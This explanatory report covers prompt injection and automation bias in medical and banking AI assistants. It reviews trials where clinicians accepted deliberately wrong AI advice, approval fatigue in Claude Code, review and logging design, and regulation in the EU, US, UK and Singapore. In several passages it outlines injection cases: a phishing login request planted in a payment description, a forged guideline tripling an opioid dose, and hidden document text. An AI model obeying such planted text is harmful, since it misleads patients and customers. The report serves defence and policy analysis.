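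A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

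If those scores average all six cases, the loss on the three corrupted cases was probably closer to 28 points. But the comparison group had correct advice, so some of the gap is the benefit of that advice. Because no group worked without AI, the trial cannot show how much worse physicians did with corrupted advice than they would have done alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients. An assistant displayed its suggestions in about half of the consultations, and the rest served as a comparison. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time. Doctors who could not see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8 per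 cent of the time, because the cases were hard. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, whose top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 per cent of assisted consultations and 62.3 per cent of the others.

The largest effect comes from an older experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

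People also follow bad advice from other people. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians inaccurate advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the clinicians' accuracy suffered whichever label the advice carried. Giving staff a way to check advice may therefore do more good than telling them to be wary of machines.

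### Reasons and sources can make wrong advice more persuasive

Explanations should help a reviewer find errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats or with no advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice. When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6 per cent with a brief answer, and 80.0 per cent with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

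The list may have looked like careful medical thinking. But the comparison is rough because the researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes, so each format was wrong on a different handful of cases. GPT-4's faulty reasoning was also accidental, but an attacker can write the reasoning deliberately, as Lee and colleagues did when they fitted a false justification to the patient's details.

In the CORA study, 46 physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

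Physicians abandoned right answers far more often when CORA's sources seemed to support its wrong ones. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The result is still worrying for any assistant that retrieves documents, because an attacker who plants a false guideline supplies both the wrong answer and a source for it.

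### Approving a draft

In practice, most approval is quicker than diagnosing a case, because a professional edits a reply or note that the assistant has written and sends it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and physicians missed two thirds of them on average. Only one physician addressed all four. epocrates adds that physicians sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited. Ninety per cent of the participants called the drafts trustworthy.

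Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the physician's note at Doctronic. If reviewers did as badly with manipulated drafts, 20 out of every 30 would get through. An attacker could choose a plausible error that was harder to spot than those in the study.

Review can work better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Misheard words often make a sentence look odd, though, while a model's errors usually read smoothly. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

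Clinicians also reject good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from an assistant that checked clinicians' decisions. They rated 91.8 per cent of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases. In another trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that they had copied the model's assessments. That trial did not plant wrong advice, so it is weak evidence of how doctors would respond to an attack, but it is a reason not to assume that doctors at work defer to a model as readily as volunteers in an experiment.

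Comparable trials with bankers or lawyers are hard to find. The medical results probably carry over in broad terms, since a lawyer reading a summary of a long filing faces much the same task. The size of the effect may differ, because automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

### Approval fatigue

The best evidence on repeated approvals comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

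Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of approval requests. That could mean most commands are safe, so the company hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

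The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also ran the study to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. That check is itself a model-based classifier, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the drop during a session is consistent with how people ordinarily click through warnings, and a physician with 60 refills in a queue is in a similar position.

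Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. People may read plans more carefully because plans arrive less often and describe something they care about. They may also reject plans over taste, so the figures do not prove that plans get a better safety review.

### What a useful review needs

A reviewer needs the source text next to the draft. At Bunq, the customer would have needed to see that the login request came with a two-cent payment from a stranger. A reviewer should also see who wrote the source and when, because the CORA study suggests that a supporting document can mislead when nobody questions where it came from. If the document could contain hidden text, the screen should show both the page and the extracted text that the model received. Otherwise, a lawyer comparing a slanted summary with the visible page would not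 see what caused the slant.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. A pharmacist could record whether a renewal looks safe before opening the assistant's draft. This takes up much of the time the assistant was meant to save, so it makes sense only for serious decisions. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch, which is a reason to keep drafts short and link each claim to the exact line in the record.

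A second opinion from software can help too. In a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, half the recommendations in six cases again contained deliberate errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that one group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three different models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. To guard against an injection, the rating models would need to avoid reading the injected text, which might mislead them too.

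Reviewers also need time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of assessments with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. (The 7 per cent covers all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice succeeded.)

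Managers can undermine these checks by treating rejections as delays. A reviewer who must write a paragraph to reject a draft, but can approve it with one click, will tend to approve it. Rejecting a draft should be just as easy, and should send the case to someone who can finish it by hand.

Finally, the software should request approval only for steps that matter, so that staff can give each request more attention. Goh and colleagues describe a hospital discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes freely, but needs a clinician's approval to update the medication list or place a referral. By contrast, the New York health system in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used software that drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80 per cent that received no response, which gave staff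 more to read.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to some drafts, as Anthropic did with commands, and stopping those drafts before they reach a patient or customer. The approval rate alone is not enough, because it can be high either when drafts are good or when reviewers miss errors.

### Tracing a manipulated answer

If a Bunq customer reports a suspicious login request from the assistant, the bank needs a log that links the assistant's answer to every payment record in the model's input. Investigators can use the log to find the two-cent transfer, identify the sending account, and search for other customers who received the same text. The answer alone would show that the assistant wrote the request, but not why. Asking the same question again may not help, because the model's output can vary from run to run and the payment may no longer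 be among the recent ones.

For each answer, a useful log would contain:

- the versions of the model and the system prompt
- the user's message and each retrieved document, with its source and version
- the answer as the model wrote it, and any changes by software
- attempted actions, including those that software blocked
- what the reviewer saw, changed and approved, and when

Goh and colleagues recommend logging blocked requests. Microsoft sends alerts from its injection filter to the same system as its other security alerts, so staff can connect them. Logging the reviewer's entries is also useful. In the New York study, audit logs let researchers reconstruct how 75 health professionals had used the drafts over almost a year. After an incident, the same kind of log would let investigators tell whether a physician introduced a wrong dose or approved one already in the draft.

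Even with a complete log, investigators may not be able to tell whether injected text or an ordinary error caused a missed tumour. If the provider still offers the version of the model that missed the tumour, they could run the same input many times with and without the injected text and compare the miss rates, as Clusmann and colleagues did.

### Confidential text in the logs

A complete log also copies confidential text, often into a system that is open to more engineers than the original files are. An attacker who got into the log could read that text without using prompt injection.

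The organisation can reduce the copying by logging a reference to each document instead of its text. The log would record the document's number and version, plus a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. An investigator with permission to open the patient's record could then retrieve the exact version that the model read. This works only if the record system keeps old versions. The organisation would still need to keep full copies of web pages and of messages that it doesn't store elsewhere.

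Redacting names and account numbers from the log protects patients and customers, but it can also remove what an investigator needs, such as a substituted account number. It is safer to keep the full text encrypted in a separate store, require two people to approve access, and delete it after a set period unless an investigation is open. A shorter period protects privacy better, but the text may be deleted before anyone knows it is needed, since a manipulated summary may come to light only when a patient's disease has progressed.

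Investigators should also be careful about using an assistant to search the logs. The log of a successful attack contains the injected text, and a model that reads it could follow the same instructions again.

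## What regulators require

Regulators already require some of the measures described so far, such as access limits, logs and human review. But the main binding rules for hospitals and banks do not mention prompt injection, and most documents that do are voluntary.

A law binds a firm whether or not the firm agrees to it, and breaking it can lead to a fine. A supervisory expectation is a regulator's explanation of how firms should meet their duties. An examiner may treat ignoring one as a sign of poor control, though it is not normally an offence. A voluntary standard binds only organisations that adopt it or promise in a contract to follow it.

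| Rule or guidance | Kind | Whom it covers | Names prompt injection? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems in the EU | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FINRA's annual oversight reports | Expectation | US brokerage firms | Not in the 2026 report's AI section | 2026 and 2027 reports published |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | Expectation | All financial institutions in Singapore | The 2025 draft did | Issued, and taking effect in 2027 and 2028 |
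| US device law, section 524B | Law | Makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet | No | In force since 2023 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Law | US healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | No | In force |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI systems | Yes, the indirect form | Published |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | Any organisation | Yes, both forms | Published in 2024 |

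### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The list does not name prompt injection, but it is not exhaustive, and an injected sentence fits the description of an input designed to make a model err.

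The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A hospital or bank that only uses the system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that being aware of this bias is not enough to prevent it.

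Whether Article 15 applies depends on what the system is for.

| Field | High-risk | Generally not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Medical-device software that needs an independent assessment under EU law; emergency patient triage; public bodies' decisions on eligibility for healthcare | Appointment booking; a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose |
| Credit | Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Detecting fraud; answering questions about an account |
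| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Car and home insurance |
| Courts | Helping a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | Routine administration; a law firm's own research tool |

A provider can claim an exemption for most of these uses, though not for medical devices, if its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision. A tool that summarises court filings could have a large influence on a decision even though a company might describe it as preparatory, because a judge who reads a slanted summary first may never look for the argument it left out.

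These duties were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, so no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The deadline for credit assessment and the other uses that the Act lists directly is now 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives a deadline of 2 August 2028. An emergency triage system that is also a medical device could fall into both categories.

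Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, a European standard written to support a particular law, regulators presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's briefing, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one such standard, on quality management. Companies therefore have no official test for whether a system's resistance to injection is "appropriate". Once the duties start, the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

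### Brokerage firms in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Member firms must follow FINRA's rules. FINRA's annual oversight report adds no rules, but firms read it closely because it reflects what examiners have found.

FINRA's 2026 report came out in December 2025 and was the first to discuss AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its section on agents, *GenAI*, warns that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. A prompt injection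 could cause each of these failures, but the section discusses them as risks of autonomy rather than of attack.

FINRA found that its members most commonly used language models to summarise documents and extract information from them. These tools are exposed to indirect injection through the documents they read, even if they aren't agents. A firm that restricts what its agents can do but treats its summarising tool as harmless would leave the more common product unprotected.

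FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they already cover assistants. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. If an assistant writes to customers, the firm has to supervise those messages. FINRA's rules on communications forbid false or misleading statements, whether a person or software drafted them.

SEC rules also require brokerage firms to keep business communications for at least three years. The rules cover a customer's email and the assistant's reply, but it is less clear whether they cover the model's full input, which an investigator would need to connect the two. FINRA suggests storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which version of the model produced an answer. A firm that kept only the messages might comply with the SEC rules but be unable to explain why its assistant wrote something false.

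In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, describes several types of agent that firms are exploring, including some that execute trades. The post states that it creates no new requirements. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* adds its own warning that prompt injection attacks on agents with broad access could leak sensitive information.

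FINRA became more specific on 7 December 2026, when it published its 2027 report. As Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, describes it, the suggested practices include:

- narrow access to the firm's systems
- no reach into systems for trading, payments or changes to accounts
- detailed activity logs
- clear authority to shut an agent down

The second practice is close to what researchers recommend when they assume that some injections will succeed. It would rule out the trade-execution agents that some members are exploring, so firms may well treat it as a starting point rather than a ban. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

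The SEC can examine the same firms. Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* reports that the agency plans to scrutinise their use of AI to make sure they are protected against attacks.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions, including banks and insurers. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that they cover generative AI and agents. Requirements for oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later.

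Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that the draft guidelines listed prompt injection as a risk that could compromise a model's responses. They also listed leaks of customer data to outside AI tools.

The MAS guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI that another company develops or runs for them (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). This matters because most banks build assistants on another company's model. A bank cannot retrain that model, but it can choose which records the model receives and which links an answer may contain, and it can require the supplier to disclose test results.

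MAS guidelines do not carry fines of their own, though MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. MAS may issue more guidance on agents. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

In November 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the main reminder is that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Executives who are personally accountable have a strong reason to ask how an assistant could go wrong, but they also need someone who knows enough to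 answer.

### Medical devices and chatbots in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company seeking approval for one must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, supply updates, and list the software components.

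FDA guidance recommends that companies model the threats to a device and test it against them. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it has to satisfy the FDA some other way. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model theft and inputs that make a model misclassify a case, but not prompt injection. A sensible threat model for a device that reads clinical notes would still include prompt injection.

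These requirements apply only to software that is a medical device. That depends on the product's intended use, which the FDA judges largely from what the maker says about it. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a device. A general chatbot can answer the same medical questions without being a device if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, although a wrong dose from either poses the same risk to the patient.

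Congress also excluded some software for health professionals in 2016. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The condition assumes that sources help doctors catch errors, but the CORA study suggests that a forged guideline could make errors harder to catch. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients directly.

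### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects electronic patient information. It applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers, and contractors that handle patient data for them, which would usually include the supplier of a hospital's assistant. These organisations must analyse the risks to that information, limit access to it, record activity in the systems that hold it, and protect it from improper alteration or destruction.

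HIPAA is well suited to cases of data theft. If instructions in a supplier's letter cause a clinic's assistant to send out a patient's record, the clinic has disclosed the record in a way HIPAA does not permit. It may have to notify the patient, and investigators can ask whether its risk analysis considered such an attack.

Bad advice is harder to fit under these rules, because a false dose in a conversation discloses nothing and changes no record. If the dose enters the physician's note, as it did in Mindgard's test, the note has arguably lost its integrity. But the system had permission to write the note, so ordinary access controls would not have detected anything wrong.

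HIPAA does not cover every company that holds health information. A person who describes symptoms to a general consumer chatbot usually has no HIPAA protection, because the company is neither treating them nor working for someone who is.

### Standards from ETSI and NIST

In 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, which build on a UK government code of practice and are now a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, and groups its requirements under 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal.

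Several requirements match defences that have done well in tests. Developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. They should check and clean inputs, design the system so that people can assess its outputs, and log what the system and its users do. The wording is so broad that two assistants with very different protection could both conform, so a certificate is less informative than the evidence behind it, such as which tools the assistant can call and what happened when someone attacked it.

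A company can use EN 304 223 to organise its work on Article 15 of the AI Act. But because EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard for the Act, conforming to it does not create a presumption that the company has complied with the article.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the agency's general framework for managing AI risk, describes direct and indirect injection. It recommends adversarial testing, in which testers attack the system as an outsider would. In August 2025 NIST began adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, including agents. US federal agencies must use that catalogue, so the adapted controls could carry more weight with them than the voluntary profile. For a private hospital or bank, NIST's work matters mainly through contracts and as a standard that a court or regulator may use to judge whether precautions were reasonable.

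### When a bank's assistant displays a phishing message

A bank's assistant could show a customer a fake login request that a stranger planted in a payment description, as in Blue41's test at Bunq.

Article 15 would not apply, even after December 2027, because answering questions about payments is not a high-risk use. It would apply then if the same assistant also judged loan applications. The AI Act already requires the bank to make clear that the customer is dealing with an AI system, but a customer who knows that may still trust the bank's app.

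The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025. It requires them to manage IT risks, test their systems and report major incidents. A bank that connects an assistant to payment records should therefore assess what those records could contain. A false message to one customer would probably not count as a major incident, so the regulator might not hear of it.

In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and FCA guidance gives the example of scams that succeed because a firm's systems were inadequate. A bank could have called this attack unforeseeable a few years ago, but that has been much harder to argue since Vissers and Van hamme published a description of it.

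FINRA's rules would apply to a brokerage firm whose assistant did the same thing, but they do not cover ordinary banks, which have to protect customer information under separate federal security standards. The message would look like a misleading communication from the brokerage firm, although a stranger supplied the words. A successful attack would not by itself violate Rule 3110, because the rule requires only reasonable supervision. An examiner would want to know why payment descriptions reached the model and why an answer could contain any link.

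If the customer enters a password on the fake site and the thief makes a payment, other laws decide who bears the loss. EU and US payment rules generally protect customers from transfers they did not authorise, with exceptions such as gross negligence in the EU. They offer much less protection if the thief persuades the customer to make the transfer. A bank that broke no rule on AI may therefore still have to refund an unauthorised transfer, and it may owe nothing for a transfer the customer was persuaded to make, even if its own assistant passed on the scam.

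None of these rules specifically requires a bank to keep a stranger's text from appearing as its own words.

### When a medical chatbot accepts an invented guideline

Now suppose a chatbot receives a false bulletin that triples the dose of an opioid, and repeats the dose as medical advice.

If the chatbot is a medical device in the EU, it will probably need an independent assessment, because EU law places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class. Article 15 would then apply from August 2028. Whether its requirement for resilience against unauthorised third parties covers the attack depends on who supplied the bulletin. A hostile browser extension that changes a patient's message is clearly the work of such a third party. Mindgard's testers, however, were using a public chatbot in the ordinary way, and a provider could argue that a user who misleads their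 own session is not a third party. In that case, a better basis for a complaint would be Article 15's separate requirement for resilience to errors and faults that arise when people interact with the system.

In the United States, the outcome again depends on whether the product is a medical device. If it is, the maker should have considered false guidelines in its threat model. If a clinic provides the chatbot, the clinic and its physicians also owe patients their ordinary duty of care, and HIPAA covers the data. Utah waived some state rules for Doctronic's prescription pilot, but a state cannot waive federal device or privacy law.

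The regulatory gap is widest for a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims. Device law and HIPAA usually do not apply, and the product is not high-risk under the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, so it could pursue a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as safe from manipulation. However, this authority does not create a clear duty to check whether a guideline is real.

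Liability law may fill part of the gap in Europe. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective can consider its cybersecurity. An injured patient could seek compensation from the maker without proving negligence, but would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the injury. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not money stolen through phishing, so it would not help the bank's customer.

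### General duties or named controls

MAS and the FCA both prefer general duties. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has said that a principles-based approach lets institutions apply proportionate risk management as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the FCA does not intend to write AI-specific rules and expects firms to use existing frameworks, such as the Consumer Duty and the personal accountability of senior managers.

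The strongest reason for this approach is that technical advice about prompt injection has become outdated. A regulator writing rules in 2024 might reasonably have required delimiters around untrusted documents. But delimiters made no useful difference in the medical tests by Sakib and colleagues, and a hospital that had installed them might have thought it had met its duty. The NCSC also warns that some risk will remain whatever an operator does, which is a reason not to simply require firms to prevent injection.

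General duties can also cover conduct nobody foresaw, such as the hidden text in Connecticut, which the court's new AI rule did not address.

When a rule requires "appropriate" security, a clinic with no security staff cannot easily tell which product to buy, and a vendor can describe almost any product as appropriate. Firms may learn what a general duty requires only after someone has been hurt and a regulator or court has decided what the firm involved should have done. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach, and called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

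The delay to the AI Act also supports this side. Article 15 leaves methods open, so companies still needed standards to explain how to comply. The EU postponed the article partly because companies lacked those standards.

The current HIPAA Security Rule lets organisations choose measures that suit their size and risks. In January 2025, the US health department proposed to replace much of that choice with specific requirements, including encryption, multi-factor authentication and a penetration test at least once a year. An auditor can check these three controls quickly, but none of them stops an assistant from following a malicious instruction in a referral letter.

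In Singapore, whether a bank applied specific controls can determine who pays for certain phishing losses. Since December 2024, the country's framework for these losses has listed duties for banks, such as a 12-hour pause on high-risk activity after a customer activates a new security token. A bank that fails in a listed duty is expected to bear the customer's loss, and the customer does not have to argue about whether the bank's security was reasonable overall. But a bank that meets every listed duty may owe nothing under the framework, even if an unlisted precaution would have stopped the theft.

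Regulators could make this choice separately for each defence. The principles behind limits on tools and data have changed little since Hardy's 1988 paper, and an auditor can verify those limits without knowing how the model works. Regulators could require them by name, along with logs that connect each answer to the text it was based on and a restriction on links in customer messages. Filters and model training change within months, and their results depend heavily on the task, so a general duty to test them against current attacks makes more sense than a prescribed method. FINRA's 2027 report moves some way towards naming limits, but only as suggested practice.

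Neither general nor specific rules deal well with a false statement in a document that the assistant is supposed to read. A regulator can require a clinic to take doses from a pharmacy record, because software can compare a dose with the record. It is much harder to write a rule for checking whether a specialist's letter is true.
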